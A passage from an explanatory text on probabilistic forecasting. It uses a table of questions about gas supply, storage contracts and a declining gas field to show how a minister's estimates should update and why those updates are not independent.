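| Will the main supplier deliver less than 90% of the contracted gas in any month before the end of 2028? | 20% | 50% | 25% | 8 points |
| Will the government sign contracts for storage that can release 25 units a day by the end of 2029? | 40% | 12% | 42% | 14 points |
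| Will the regulator report by the end of 2030 that the gas field can supply fewer than 25 units on a cold day? | 90% | 32% | 12% | 4 points |

For each question, her estimates after the two possible answers, weighted by the chance of each answer, must average to her current estimate. For the supplier, 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 25% = 30%. If the average were 40%, she would already have a reason to raise her estimate. The last column averages the sizes of the two updates using the same weights, which for the supplier gives 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

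The question about the gas field is the least informative, although the field is central to explaining why a shortage threatens. Everyone already expects it to decline, so only a surprise would change the estimate much. The storage question is the most informative, but the minister partly controls the answer. She shouldn't read the difference between 12% and 42% as the effect of building storage. Governments may be more likely to build storage when they have other reasons to worry about gas. If so, the true effect is larger than the table suggests.

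She also shouldn't treat the updates as independent. If the supplier fails to deliver and the government still signs no storage contracts, combining the two updates that way gives 63%, but the real probability could be well above that, because a lack of storage matters most when the supplier is unreliable. Her officials should therefore re-estimate the remaining branches after each answer, and keep the old estimates so that she can see whether they changed their minds as much as they had said they would.
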